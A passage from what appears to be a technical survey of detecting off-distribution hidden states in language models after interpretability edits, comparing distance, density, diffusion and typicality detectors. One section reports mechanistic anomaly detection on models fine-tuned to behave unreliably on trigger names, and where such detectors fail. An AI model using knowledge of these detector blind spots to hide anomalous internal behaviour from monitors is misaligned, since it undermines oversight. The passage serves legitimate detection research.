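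$$d_k(\hat h) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{x \in N_k(\hat h)} \lVert \hat h - x \rVert$$

The threshold is a high quantile of the natural states' own scores. A researcher computing these scores has to exclude each state from its own neighbours. Otherwise, with $k = 1$, every natural state scores zero and the detector flags everything else.

This method requires no training, but its bank of stored states can be large. A bank of 100,000 Llama 8B states takes 1.6 gigabytes at 32 bits per number, and an exact check compares the edited state with all of them.

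The detector would catch a state in the middle of a gap, but it is insensitive to small shifts in high dimensions, where natural states are usually far from even their closest neighbours. Suppose that distance is typically $R$, and an edit moves a state by $0.2R$ at right angles to the lines joining it to its neighbours. The new distance is $\sqrt{R^2 + (0.2R)^2} \approx 1.02R$. The detector will miss the edit if natural scores vary by more than a couple of percent, even if natural states don't vary at all in the direction of the edit. Rescaling each direction by its natural spread before measuring distance helps, but it runs into the estimation problems above.

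The local outlier factor is a variant for data that is denser in some regions than in others. It roughly compares a state's distance to its neighbours with those neighbours' distances to their own neighbours, so a natural state in a sparse region doesn't look strange just because its neighbours are far away.

### Local PCA residual and local linear reconstruction

Two other detectors treat the natural states as a surface that looks flat up close. Grant and colleagues used both. For the first, they take the nearest neighbours of each reference state $x_i$, run PCA on them, and keep enough directions to explain 95% of the local variance. If $P_i$ projects onto those directions, the residual is

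$$D_{\text{PCA}}(\hat h) = \min_i \lVert (I - P_i)(\hat h - x_i) \rVert.$$

This measures movement away from the surface and ignores movement along it. But the flat approximation at $x_i$ extends forever, beyond the natural states. Suppose the natural states form a circle of radius 1, and the local PCA recovers the tangent line at each point. Every point outside the circle lies on one of these tangent lines, so it gets a residual of zero however far away it is, while the centre gets a residual of 1.

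Grant and colleagues refer to the tangent space at the nearest reference state. Using only that tangent space fixes this example, giving the point $(1, 5)$ a residual of 4.1, its true distance from the circle. It doesn't fix extrapolation in general. If the natural states fill the segment from 0 to 1 on a line, the point at 10 on the same line still has a residual of zero. Fitting also takes a lot of compute, since every reference state needs its own PCA, and PCA on $k$ neighbours can find at most $k$ directions of local variation.

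Local linear reconstruction error measures how well a weighted combination of the edited state's own $k$ nearest neighbours can reproduce it:

$$D_{\text{LLR}}(\hat h) = \min_{w} \Big\lVert \hat h - \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j x_j \Big\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

Grant and colleagues call this a convex combination, but their constraint allows negative weights. Neighbours at 0 and 1 can therefore reproduce the point 10 exactly, with weights of $-9$ and $10$. The small regularizer they add for numerical stability also discourages such extreme weights. Requiring non-negative weights would correctly give an error of 9. But a point in a gap between neighbours could still have zero error, since equal weights on 2 and 6 give exactly 4. A researcher who worries about gaps should also use nearest-neighbour distance.

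### Kernel density

Kernel density estimation places a small Gaussian bump on each reference state and adds them up:

$$\hat p(\hat h) = \frac{1}{n (2\pi b^2)^{d/2}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \hat h - x_i \rVert^2}{2b^2}\right)$$

The anomaly score is $-\log \hat p(\hat h)$, and the bandwidth $b$ sets the width of the bumps. In one or two dimensions, the density estimate gives a smooth picture of where natural states are common. In thousands of dimensions, the score mostly reduces to the distance to the nearest neighbour.

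For example, suppose natural states follow a standard Gaussian with $d = 4096$ and the reference set has 1,000 states. Silverman's rule, a common formula for choosing the bandwidth, gives $b \approx 1$. Two natural states are typically at a squared distance of about $2d = 8192$. If one reference state's squared distance from $\hat h$ is 2% greater than another's, it contributes $e^{82}$ times less to the sum, so one or two states determine the score. The method then takes as much computation as nearest-neighbour distance and has most of the same weaknesses. It can also give a higher density to states that are too close to the mean than to natural ones.

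### Comparing two sets of states

All of these detectors score one state at a time. A different family of measures compares a whole set of edited states with a whole set of natural ones. For two sets of $N$ states, the earth mover's distance pairs every edited state with a different natural state so that the average distance is as small as possible:

$$\text{EMD} = \min_{\pi} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert x_i - \hat h_{\pi(i)} \rVert$$

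The Fréchet distance uses only the means and covariances of the two sets:

$$\text{FD} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

Neither the earth mover's distance nor the Fréchet distance can show that an individual edited state is natural. If 999 edited states coincide with natural ones and the thousandth is 50 away from its match, the earth mover's distance is only 0.05. The Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances, so it can be zero even if almost every edited state is unnatural. For example, if a component naturally writes 2 or 6 equally often, its values have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. Edited values drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation would give a distance of zero, although almost none of them would be exactly 2 or 6. A large distance also doesn't show that any individual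 state is unnatural. If a researcher copies the same natural state into 1,000 prompts, the edited set is far from the natural one although each state in it is natural.

Both measures also need a baseline, because two finite samples from the same distribution are never identical. In 4,096 dimensions, two samples of 1,000 states from a standard Gaussian have an earth mover's distance of roughly 90. Shifting one sample by 10 standard deviations in a single direction increases the distance by less than 1. So a value only slightly above the baseline may reflect a large shift in a few directions.

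### What Grant and colleagues measured

Grant and colleagues applied these measures to three kinds of intervention on Llama-type models:

| Intervention | Model and layer | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a mean difference | Llama 3 8B Instruct, layer 10 in the plots | 100 contexts at 4 token positions |
| Replacing states with autoencoder reconstructions | Llama 3 8B Instruct, layer 25 | 2,000 states |
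| Distributed alignment search | A 7-billion-parameter model, at the layer an earlier study used | 1,000 states |

They paired each edited state with the natural state it was supposed to approximate. For an autoencoder, this is the autoencoder's input. For distributed alignment search, it is a state with the intended variable values, as described earlier. They also used these natural states for the baseline, so the baseline includes any difference caused by the choice of inputs alone.

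The earth mover's distance exceeded the natural baseline for all three methods. Grant and colleagues also compared edited and natural states using the local PCA, local reconstruction and kernel density scores, and several nearest-neighbour and pairing distances. The results are good evidence that departures from natural states are common, even for methods whose edits have the intended effect on behaviour. We can't infer what share of the edited states a detector would flag, because the measurements are averages over sets of states. Grant and colleagues also state that the departures don't invalidate the methods.

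For the mean-difference plots, Grant and colleagues chose layer 10 because it had the lowest earth mover's distance of any layer. A reader who takes these plots as typical will therefore underestimate the departures by that measure. The distance they report for this method is an average over all layers. They also note that the distance didn't always match how different the states looked in the plots. Some mismatch is expected, because the plots show only the top two principal components and the distance uses every dimension.

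### A diffusion model of hidden states

A researcher can train a second network to learn the shape of natural states instead of choosing a formula for it. In the largest attempt so far, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on one billion hidden states (*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*). A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data and can then generate new examples by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps.

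The states came from web text, from the middle layer of a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters and another with 8 billion. Luo and colleagues used every token position except the first. They standardised each state to get $z$, drew Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1, and mixed them:

$$z_t = (1 - t)\,z + t\,\epsilon$$

The network $\hat u$ receives $z_t$ and $t$, and training minimises its squared error in predicting the direction from the data to the noise:

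$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \hat u(z_t, t) - (\epsilon - z) \big\rVert^2$$

Fitting such a model takes a lot of compute. The best model for the 1-billion-parameter Llama has 3.3 billion parameters, and the longest training run took 5.6 days on one A100 GPU. Luo and colleagues also found that each halving of the gap between the loss and its floor takes about 60 times as much compute.

To see how realistic the generated states were, they compared 50,000 of them with real ones by Fréchet distance. They did the same for reconstructions from existing sparse autoencoders, and for two samples of real states, which gives a floor:

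| Compared with real states | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Other real states (floor) | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Autoencoder reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |
| Best diffusion model's samples | 0.53 | 5.93 |

The autoencoders had an advantage in this comparison because they started from real states, while the diffusion models started from pure noise. The diffusion model still did much better on the smaller Llama, but only slightly better on the larger one, where both distances were more than twice the floor.

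Luo and colleagues also replaced hidden states in Llama 8B with reconstructions and measured the increase in Llama's prediction loss. To get a reconstruction from the diffusion model, they mixed a real state half and half with noise and had the diffusion model remove the noise. The loss rose by 0.198 with the autoencoder and by 0.051 with the diffusion model. The diffusion model's increase in loss was about 74% smaller than the autoencoder's, while its excess Fréchet distance over the floor was about 23% smaller.

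This comparison isn't clean, because the diffusion model's distance is for states it generated from scratch and its loss is for states it reconstructed. But a simpler argument also suggests that distance can be low when damage is high. If a researcher replaced every hidden state with a random natural one from another document, the Fréchet distance would be at its minimum, but the language model's predictions would probably be terrible. Conversely, as noted earlier, some departures from natural states have no effect on later layers.

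Plots can also miss differences between reconstructed and real states. Luo and colleagues found the autoencoder's reconstructions for Llama 8B relatively indistinguishable from real states in the top two principal components, even though their Fréchet distance was 6.91, against a floor of 2.60.

### Turning a generative model into a detector

Luo and colleagues used their model mainly to correct steered states. They suggest that a high diffusion loss might also flag unusual ones, but they didn't test this. The simplest version would compute the training error for a single edited state, averaged over $m$ draws of noise at a fixed level $t$:

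$$A(\hat h) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \big\lVert \hat u\big((1-t)\hat z + t\epsilon_j,\; t\big) - (\epsilon_j - \hat z) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat z$ is the standardised edited state. Natural states also have a substantial error, because no network can exactly recover the noise in a mixture. So researchers would need to compute $A$ for natural states that the model didn't train on, preferably with the same noise draws, and see where the edited state's score falls among theirs. They would also have to choose $t$, train a model for each layer they want to check, and test whether the score detects off-distribution states they make on purpose.

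Even then, the detector would inherit the model's errors. The Llama 8B model's distribution measurably differs from the natural one, with a Fréchet distance of 5.93 against a floor of 2.60, and a detector based on it may flag natural states or pass unnatural ones wherever the two differ. It would also be a marginal detector, since the model covers one token position at a time, so it couldn't detect a whole-state copy.

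Barkley and colleagues did build a working detector from a diffusion model, though a much smaller one. It has about 8 million parameters, trains in two minutes, and takes 5.4 milliseconds to check a state from Qwen3-4B. Instead of the loss, it uses the gradient of the log density, $g(z) = \nabla_z \log p(z)$, which a diffusion model approximates at each noise level. The detector compares the squared length of this gradient with how quickly the gradient changes:

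$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert g(z) \rVert^2}{-\text{Tr}\,\nabla_z g(z)}$$

For a standard Gaussian, $g(z) = -z$, so $T(z) = \lVert z \rVert^2 / d$. This is close to 1 for nearly all samples, 0 at the mean, and large far from the mean. Barkley and colleagues fit a kernel density to the values of $T$ on natural states and flag rare values, whether too high or too low. The kernel density works well because $T$ is a single number. They found a broad range of noise levels that worked across vision and language models. Below this range, the detector reacts to unimportant details, and above it, the noise erases the structure the detector needs.

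They tested it on two tasks about recognising unusual text, and compared it with the regularized Mahalanobis distance:

| AUROC | Diffusion detector | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, requests of an unfamiliar kind | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, text from other sources | 0.764 | 0.939 |
| Qwen3-4B, requests of an unfamiliar kind | 0.900 | 0.903 |
| Qwen3-4B, text from other sources | 0.949 | 0.951 |

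The learned detector never beat the simple one here, although it did on one of the two tasks with BERT, an older language model. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as models get larger. That may not be true for interventions. The study averaged the hidden states over all tokens before scoring, so an edit at one position in a 20-token prompt would move the average by only a twentieth of the edit's size. An intervention may also change only one feature of a hidden state, while unusual text changes many at once.

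### Detectors on unusual model behaviour

Detecting that a model is working in an unusual way is harder when the text looks normal. This is the aim of mechanistic anomaly detection. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tests a wide range of detectors on this task.

They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as "Alice", and to use an unreliable rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as "Bob". The questions covered arithmetic and topics like city populations and the sentiment of a text. They fitted the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then used harder questions and other names to test whether the detectors scored Bob-like prompts higher than Alice-like ones.

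Average AUROCs were well above chance but far from reliable:

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Local outlier factor on estimated ablation effects | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

EleutherAI's earlier report on the same project gave 0.871 for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral. The third row replaces the hidden state with estimates of how much ablating each attention head would change the model's answer. Unlike the other methods, quantum entropy also uses the unlabelled test states. It rescales them by the natural spread and gives extra weight to the directions in which they vary more than the reference states do. This could suit interpretability experiments, where a researcher usually has hundreds of states from the same editing procedure.

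Detector performance varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On Llama, the mean AUROC across detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 on the five arithmetic tasks, but between 0.41 and 0.53 on the other five. For some of those other tasks, Llama hadn't properly learned to treat the two groups of names differently, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so for city populations, but the mean AUROC was still only 0.494, compared with 0.909 for Mistral. Validating a detector on one model would therefore not have shown how well it worked on the other.

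Some of the errors came from the reference set. In a set of science questions, over 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". A detector fitted on the easy questions is likely to flag all the hard ones as anomalous, whichever name is in the prompt. Detectors can also score well by recognising the name. An earlier method reached an average AUROC of 0.95 partly in this way, using a single name for each type of behaviour. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral got worse or stayed about the same on every task but one.

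Unlike states produced by interventions, every state in the experiment came from a real prompt, so all of them were natural in the broad sense. The Bob-like states were unusual only relative to the Alice-like reference. A steered state with a feature at ten times its normal value should be much easier to detect, but a subtle edit may be harder. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when the squared distance between the two groups' average states was less than 1% of the total variance, and many patches move a state by less than that.

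Running several detectors may not help much. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs for the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor, and 0.99 with those for a simple count of autoencoder features never active on the reference states. So an edited state passing all three is only slightly better evidence than it passing one. The detectors based on ablation effects were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, and sometimes did modestly better than chance where the others failed completely. However, simply combining the two kinds didn't improve the results.

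The weakest of the detectors that model hidden states was also the one that estimates their probability most directly. A normalizing flow is a reversible network $f$ that turns hidden states into a variable with a simple known distribution $p_Z$, which gives an exact formula for the density it assigns to any state:

$$\log p(h) = \log p_Z(f(h)) + \log \left\lvert \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial h} \right\rvert$$

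On Llama, scoring states by this density gave an average AUROC of 0.581. On the addition task it gave 0.475, slightly worse than guessing. Scoring by the Mahalanobis distance of the same flow's outputs gave 0.994 on that task, so the outputs contained the information needed to separate the two groups, even though the density score did not separate them.

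## Why high likelihood or small distance does not show that a state is natural

The failure of that flow's density score is an example of a wider problem. A state can have a higher density than natural states, or lie closer to their mean, even though the network almost never produces it. This can happen even when the researcher knows the density exactly. Some common ablations produce such states.

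### Where natural states lie

Suppose the $d = 4096$ coordinates of a natural state are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance $D^2$ from the mean is then the sum of the squared coordinates, each of which has mean 1 and variance 2, so $D^2$ has mean 4,096 and standard deviation $\sqrt{8192} \approx 90$. Natural states therefore lie about $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ from the mean, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The density is $e^{2048}$ times higher at the mean than at distance 64, but natural states practically never occur near the mean.

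This happens because there is so little space near the mean. The chance of landing at distance $r$ is the density there times the amount of space at that distance:

$$p(r) \propto r^{d-1} e^{-r^2/2}$$

The density term falls as $r$ grows, but the space term grows faster until $r = \sqrt{d-1}$, just under 64. Nearly all samples lie in a thin shell around that distance, called the Gaussian's typical set.

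Real hidden states aren't Gaussian, but $D^2$ averages exactly $d$ for any distribution if the researcher uses its true mean and covariance. The distribution's shape affects only how widely $D^2$ spreads around $d$. If natural states also vary by 10% in overall scale, for example, the standard deviation of $D^2$ rises from 90 to about 820. The mean state, which has $D^2 = 0$, is then still 5 standard deviations below the average $D^2$.

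### Mean ablation

Replacing a whole state with the mean gives $D = 0$. A detector that only flags large distances ranks this state as the most normal, even though its score is 45 standard deviations below the average for natural states. Flagging unusually low scores as well as high ones fixes this case.

Smaller ablations can still look natural when the whole state is scored. Suppose a researcher mean-ablates a 128-dimensional block, the size of one attention head's output in Llama 3.1 8B. This removes 128 of the 4,096 terms in the sum, so $D^2$ falls by 128 on average, which is only 1.4 standard deviations and well within the natural range. But if the researcher scores the block alone, its natural $D^2$ averages 128 with a standard deviation of 16, so the ablated block's score of 0 is 8 standard deviations low. The edited part is therefore worth scoring separately, in addition to the whole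 state.

These numbers assume that the block varies independently of the rest of the state. If the rest of the state linearly predicts a share $\rho$ of the variance in each of the block's directions, mean ablation changes the average full score by

$$128\left(\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} - 1\right).$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the average score doesn't change. With $\rho = 0.9$, it rises by 1,024, or 11 standard deviations, because the ablated block no longer matches the rest of the state. The same ablation can therefore make a state look too normal, ordinary or very strange, depending on how redundant the block is.

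Even in low dimensions, the mean can score well because a single Gaussian can peak in a gap in the data, as it does for the component that writes 2 or 6. More flexible models can also misfit their data, and *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) argues that generative models of images probably do. In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) trained a normalizing flow on two-dimensional points from two clusters. It gave the real points an average log-likelihood of $-3.25$, and points near the origin, where there was almost no data, a similar $-4.87$. When they gave the flow a base distribution with two peaks instead of one, the log-likelihood near the origin dropped to $-40.11$.

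### Likelihood inversion in image models

Researchers first studied this problem closely in models of images. A natural way to detect unfamiliar images is to train a generative model and flag images with low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that this can fail completely. They trained a normalizing flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and scored photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN. They also trained it on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and scored handwritten digits (MNIST). The scores are in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely:

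| Training data | Score on new images of the same kind | Score on unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a difference of 1.075 bits per dimension means the model assigned a typical house-number image about $2^{3300}$ times the density it assigned a typical CIFAR-10 image. Yet the images it generated never looked like house numbers.

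Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem, and averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models didn't help. Images of a single colour got the best score, 0.589. However, the effect ran in only one direction, as a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean but a smaller variance. As a test, they moved the pixel values of images in both datasets toward mid-grey, and the likelihoods rose. They also separated Glow's log-likelihood into its two terms, the density of the flow's output and the volume correction. The output density was slightly lower for SVHN, as it should be, but the volume term outweighed this difference. Similarly, Johnston and colleagues found that the outputs of the flow fitted to Llama separated the two groups when its density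 didn't. The volume term can't be the whole explanation, though, since SVHN still got higher likelihoods in a version of Glow where that term was the same for every image.

### Entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give a more general account. If $Q$ is the distribution of the states being scored and $p$ is the model's density, then the average log-likelihood is

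$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p(x)] = -\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) - H(Q).$$

The KL divergence measures how badly $p$ describes $Q$, which is what an anomaly detector should respond to. The entropy $H(Q)$ measures how spread out $Q$ is. States that vary little have low entropy, so their average log-likelihood under $p$ can be higher than that of natural states even when $p$ describes $Q$ poorly.

For example, suppose an intervention shrinks natural states toward their mean by a factor of 0.8 in the 4,096-dimensional Gaussian. The KL divergence rises from 0 to 177 nats (a nat is the unit of log-likelihood with natural logarithms), while the entropy falls by $4096 \ln(1/0.8) \approx 914$ nats. The shrunken states therefore gain about 737 nats of log-likelihood on average, even though they lie at distance 51 from the mean instead of 64, and natural states almost never lie that close. Averaging two unrelated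 natural states has a larger effect because it shrinks them by a factor of 0.71.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often an off-distribution state has a higher likelihood than an in-distribution one, which the average gain alone doesn't determine. If the average gain is $m$ and the variance of the difference in log-likelihood between two random states, one from each set, is $s^2$, the off-distribution state has the higher likelihood with probability at least $1 - s^2/m^2$. In the shrinkage example, $m = 737$ and $s^2 \approx 2887$, so this happens over 99% of the time, and a detector that flags low density would have an AUROC below 0.01.

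### Thin regions and model errors

A model can also give a region high density but almost no probability, if the region is thin enough. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross et al., 2024) illustrates this with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The first is wide in two directions and thin in the third. The second is wide in one direction, thin in the other two, and has a very small weight. Suppose the wide directions have a standard deviation of 1, the thin ones 0.0001, and the second Gaussian has a weight of 0.001. Only about one sample in a thousand comes from the second Gaussian, but its weighted peak density is about ten times that of the first.

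This would explain why inversion happens in only one direction. A model can give high density to simple images, which vary in few directions, without generating them. If it gave high density to images that vary in more directions than its training data, those images would take up so much volume that the model would have to generate them. Kamkari and colleagues therefore accept an input only if both its likelihood and the local dimension of the model's distribution around it are high. Their test helps with thin regions, but not with mean ablation in the Gaussian example, because the Gaussian spreads out in all 4,096 directions around its mean and so the mean meets both conditions.

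The explanations so far leave open whether the model is wrong about the data. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failures to errors in the model's density estimate. They question whether the relevant unfamiliar images lie where the true density is high. This seems right for house numbers. If a collection contains only animals and vehicles, its true density at a picture of a house number should be close to zero, so a model that assigns the picture a high density is wrong. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem partly agree. If the two kinds of data don't overlap and the model is perfect, the KL divergence is infinite and no difference in entropy can offset it.

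*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) suggests a cause for such errors. The paper reports that flows learn correlations between nearby pixels, and general ways of transforming images that aren't specific to the training data. As a result, a smooth image can get a high likelihood whatever it shows.

But model error can't explain why samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian almost never fall near its mean, where the density is highest, because this happens even when the density is known exactly. Both problems probably affect hidden states. If a component writes only 2 or 6, a single Gaussian fitted to its outputs wrongly gives 4 a high density. And however well the researcher estimated the density, most high-dimensional states would still lie in a shell away from the mean.

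Zhang and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee better-than-chance performance without assumptions about which off-distribution states matter. Roughly, this is because every useful detector accepts some region, and someone can always construct a distribution of anomalies inside it. The claim that a detector finds off-distribution states is therefore incomplete until the researcher specifies which kind.

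### Changes of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, make a more basic objection, which doesn't depend on estimation error or high dimensions. Density depends on the coordinates in which someone writes down the data. If $f$ is an invertible change of coordinates, the density formula for normalizing flows, rearranged, gives

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{\left\lvert \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right\rvert}.$$

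The density rises where $f$ pushes points together and falls where it spreads them out. Suppose a value $x$ between 0 and 1 has density $2x$. The density is 1.8 at 0.9 and 0.6 at 0.3, so 0.3 looks more anomalous. If the researcher records $x^4$ instead, the density becomes 0.62 for the first point and 5.6 for the second. The ranking reverses, although both densities are exact and describe the same two events. Recording $x^2$ makes the density 1 everywhere, so neither point looks more anomalous. Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak conditions, a transformation that makes the density uniform exists in any number of dimensions.

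The Gaussian shell gives another example. If we describe each state by its length and a set of angles, the factor $r^{d-1}$ becomes part of the density. The mean, which had the highest density before, now has a density of zero.

One could reply that the coordinates of a hidden state aren't arbitrary, because later layers read them through particular weight matrices. This matters less than it might seem, since linear changes of coordinates are harmless for densities. Their determinant is the same everywhere, so they shift every log-density by the same constant and leave the ranking alone. Rotating or standardising the states therefore doesn't affect a density ranking, or a ranking by full Mahalanobis distance after refitting. (It can change rankings by Euclidean nearest-neighbour distance, or by Mahalanobis distance with shrinkage.)

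A researcher could reasonably fit a detector either before or after the nonlinear normalization that precedes each attention and MLP part, and the choice can change the result. For example, multiplying the whole state by 15 puts it far from every natural state before normalization, but leaves it practically identical to the original after normalization. The next attention layer then receives practically the same input as without the edit, but it adds its output to a stream that is 15 times larger, so that output has about a fifteenth of its usual influence on later layers. Because both results are informative, it makes sense to run the detector on both versions and report which one flagged the edit.

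### The typicality test

If natural states lie in a shell, the obvious remedy is to test whether a state lies in the shell. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed a test that does this for any model with a computable likelihood. It takes a batch of $M$ inputs and compares their average negative log-likelihood with the model's entropy:

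$$\hat\epsilon = \left\lvert \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H \right\rvert$$

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a generative model, keeping some natural data aside.
2. Estimate $H$ as the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the training data. In preliminary experiments, this worked better than averaging over samples from the model.
3. Draw many batches of size $M$ from the data set aside, with replacement, and compute $\hat\epsilon$ for each.
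4. Set the threshold at a high quantile of these values, such as the 99th percentile.
5. Compute $\hat\epsilon$ for the new batch and flag it if the value is above the threshold.

For a Gaussian and a single state, $\hat\epsilon$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lvert D^2 - d \rvert$. With $d = 4096$, the standard deviation of $\tfrac{1}{2}(D^2 - d)$ is about 45 for natural states. The value of $\hat\epsilon$ is 2,048 at the mean and about 737 for states shrunk by a factor of 0.8, so the test easily flags both.

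On images, it repaired several of the failures from the earlier paper, but usually needed more than two images at a time:

| Training data and model | Unfamiliar images | Flagged, $M=2$ | Flagged, $M=10$ | Flagged, $M=25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Glow | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST, Glow | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST, Glow | NotMNIST (letters) | 8% | 69% | 100% |
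| ImageNet, Glow | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| FashionMNIST, PixelCNN | NotMNIST (letters) | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The false-alarm rate was between 1% and 5% in these experiments. In the last row, the likelihoods of familiar and unfamiliar images had almost the same distribution, so no test based on likelihood alone could separate them. The same happened with a Glow model trained on faces and tested on CIFAR-10.

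When a researcher applies one edit to many prompts, averaging the scores makes a shift easier to detect because it reduces the noise but not the shift. In the Gaussian example, mean-ablating one attention head moves a single state's score by 1.4 standard deviations. For the average score of 25 independent states, the same shift is 7 standard deviations. But the average doesn't show which states are off-distribution, and deviations in opposite directions can cancel.

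Another reason the test is weak for a single state is that it reduces 4,096 coordinates to one number. A state that is 64 standard deviations from the mean in one direction and exactly at the mean in all the others has a $D^2$ of 4,096, so $\hat\epsilon$ is zero and the state looks typical. Natural states would rarely be more than 5 standard deviations out in any direction. Less extreme changes can also offset each other. Mean-ablating a 128-dimensional block lowers $D^2$ by 128 on average, and steering by 11.3 standard deviations in another direction raises it by 128, so doing both does not change the average score.

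Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem describe the same weakness in terms of entropy. The test accounts for the entropy of the natural states but not of the edited ones, so the edited states' low entropy can cancel out their poor fit. The test result also depends on the choice of coordinates. In the levelled coordinates from the previous subsection, every state has the same density, so $\hat\epsilon$ is always zero.

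*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) proposes a test for single inputs. The test maps an input into the flow's noise space, where familiar inputs should look like samples of Gaussian noise, and measures how well the result fits. In principle, such a test can use all the coordinates, so it could reject a point with one coordinate at 64 and the other 4,095 at zero, which looks nothing like a sample of Gaussian noise.

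### Likelihood ratios and added noise

Another approach is to compare two likelihoods. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, developed it for bacterial DNA. A model trained on known classes of bacteria barely distinguished new ones by likelihood, with an AUROC of 0.626, because the likelihood depended heavily on how many of a sequence's letters were G or C. They trained a second, background model on the same sequences with some letters randomly replaced. This destroys the characteristic patterns but keeps the general statistics. The score is the difference in log-likelihood:

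$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p_{\text{background}}(x)$$

If both models capture the general statistics equally well, those statistics cancel and only the characteristic patterns are left. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) points out that this condition is hard to meet, and corrects for the input's complexity instead of training a background model.

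Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain the success of likelihood ratios by the fact that the entropy $H(Q)$ appears in both averages and cancels. What is left is the difference between two KL divergences, so the background model has to be a suitable one. Suppose a researcher uses the same Gaussian for natural states as before, and a background Gaussian with the same mean and twice the standard deviation. The ratio is then

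$$\mathrm{LLR}(h) = -\tfrac{3}{8} D^2 + \text{constant}.$$

This score is still highest at the mean. States shrunk by 0.8 score 553 nats better than natural ones, instead of 737. A ratio against a broader reference, such as all text instead of the experiment's own sentence template, could easily have this problem.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, instead raise the entropy of suspicious inputs. Their method measures the cosine similarity $\lambda$ between an image's features and those of its closest match in a stored set of familiar images, using a separate pretrained network. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $(1-\lambda)\alpha$, where $\alpha$ sets the overall strength, and computes the likelihood of the noisy image. Unfamiliar images get more noise, so their likelihood drops more. The paper compares this with earlier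 methods, applied to single images:

| AUROC | CIFAR-10, SVHN unfamiliar | CIFAR-10, faces unfamiliar | MNIST, FashionMNIST unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.979 |
| Typicality (entropy) | 0.887 | 0.363 | 0.969 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.087 |
| Added noise | 0.992 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| Similarity $\lambda$ alone | 0.995 | 0.989 | 1.000 |

The typicality test and the likelihood ratio each fix the first case but fail badly on another. Adding noise works in all three, but so does using $\lambda$ alone. Discarding the image and scoring only noise of the right strength works about as well, so most of the success seems to come from the similarity measure. The likelihood did contribute when Kim and Yoon replaced $\lambda$ with a deliberately weak signal. With house numbers as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, combining the likelihood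 with that signal raised the AUROC from 0.759 to 0.816.

The method would probably miss mean ablation if it were applied directly to hidden states. In the Gemma 3 study, for example, the mean-ablated states were so close in direction to the originals that they would get almost no noise.

### Backward rankings in language models

Inversion does not occur in every kind of data. Kim and Yoon cite companion work on why it rarely appears in tabular data. Hidden states are not images either, so inversion might not occur in them, but Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, found it in detectors based on language models' internal activity.

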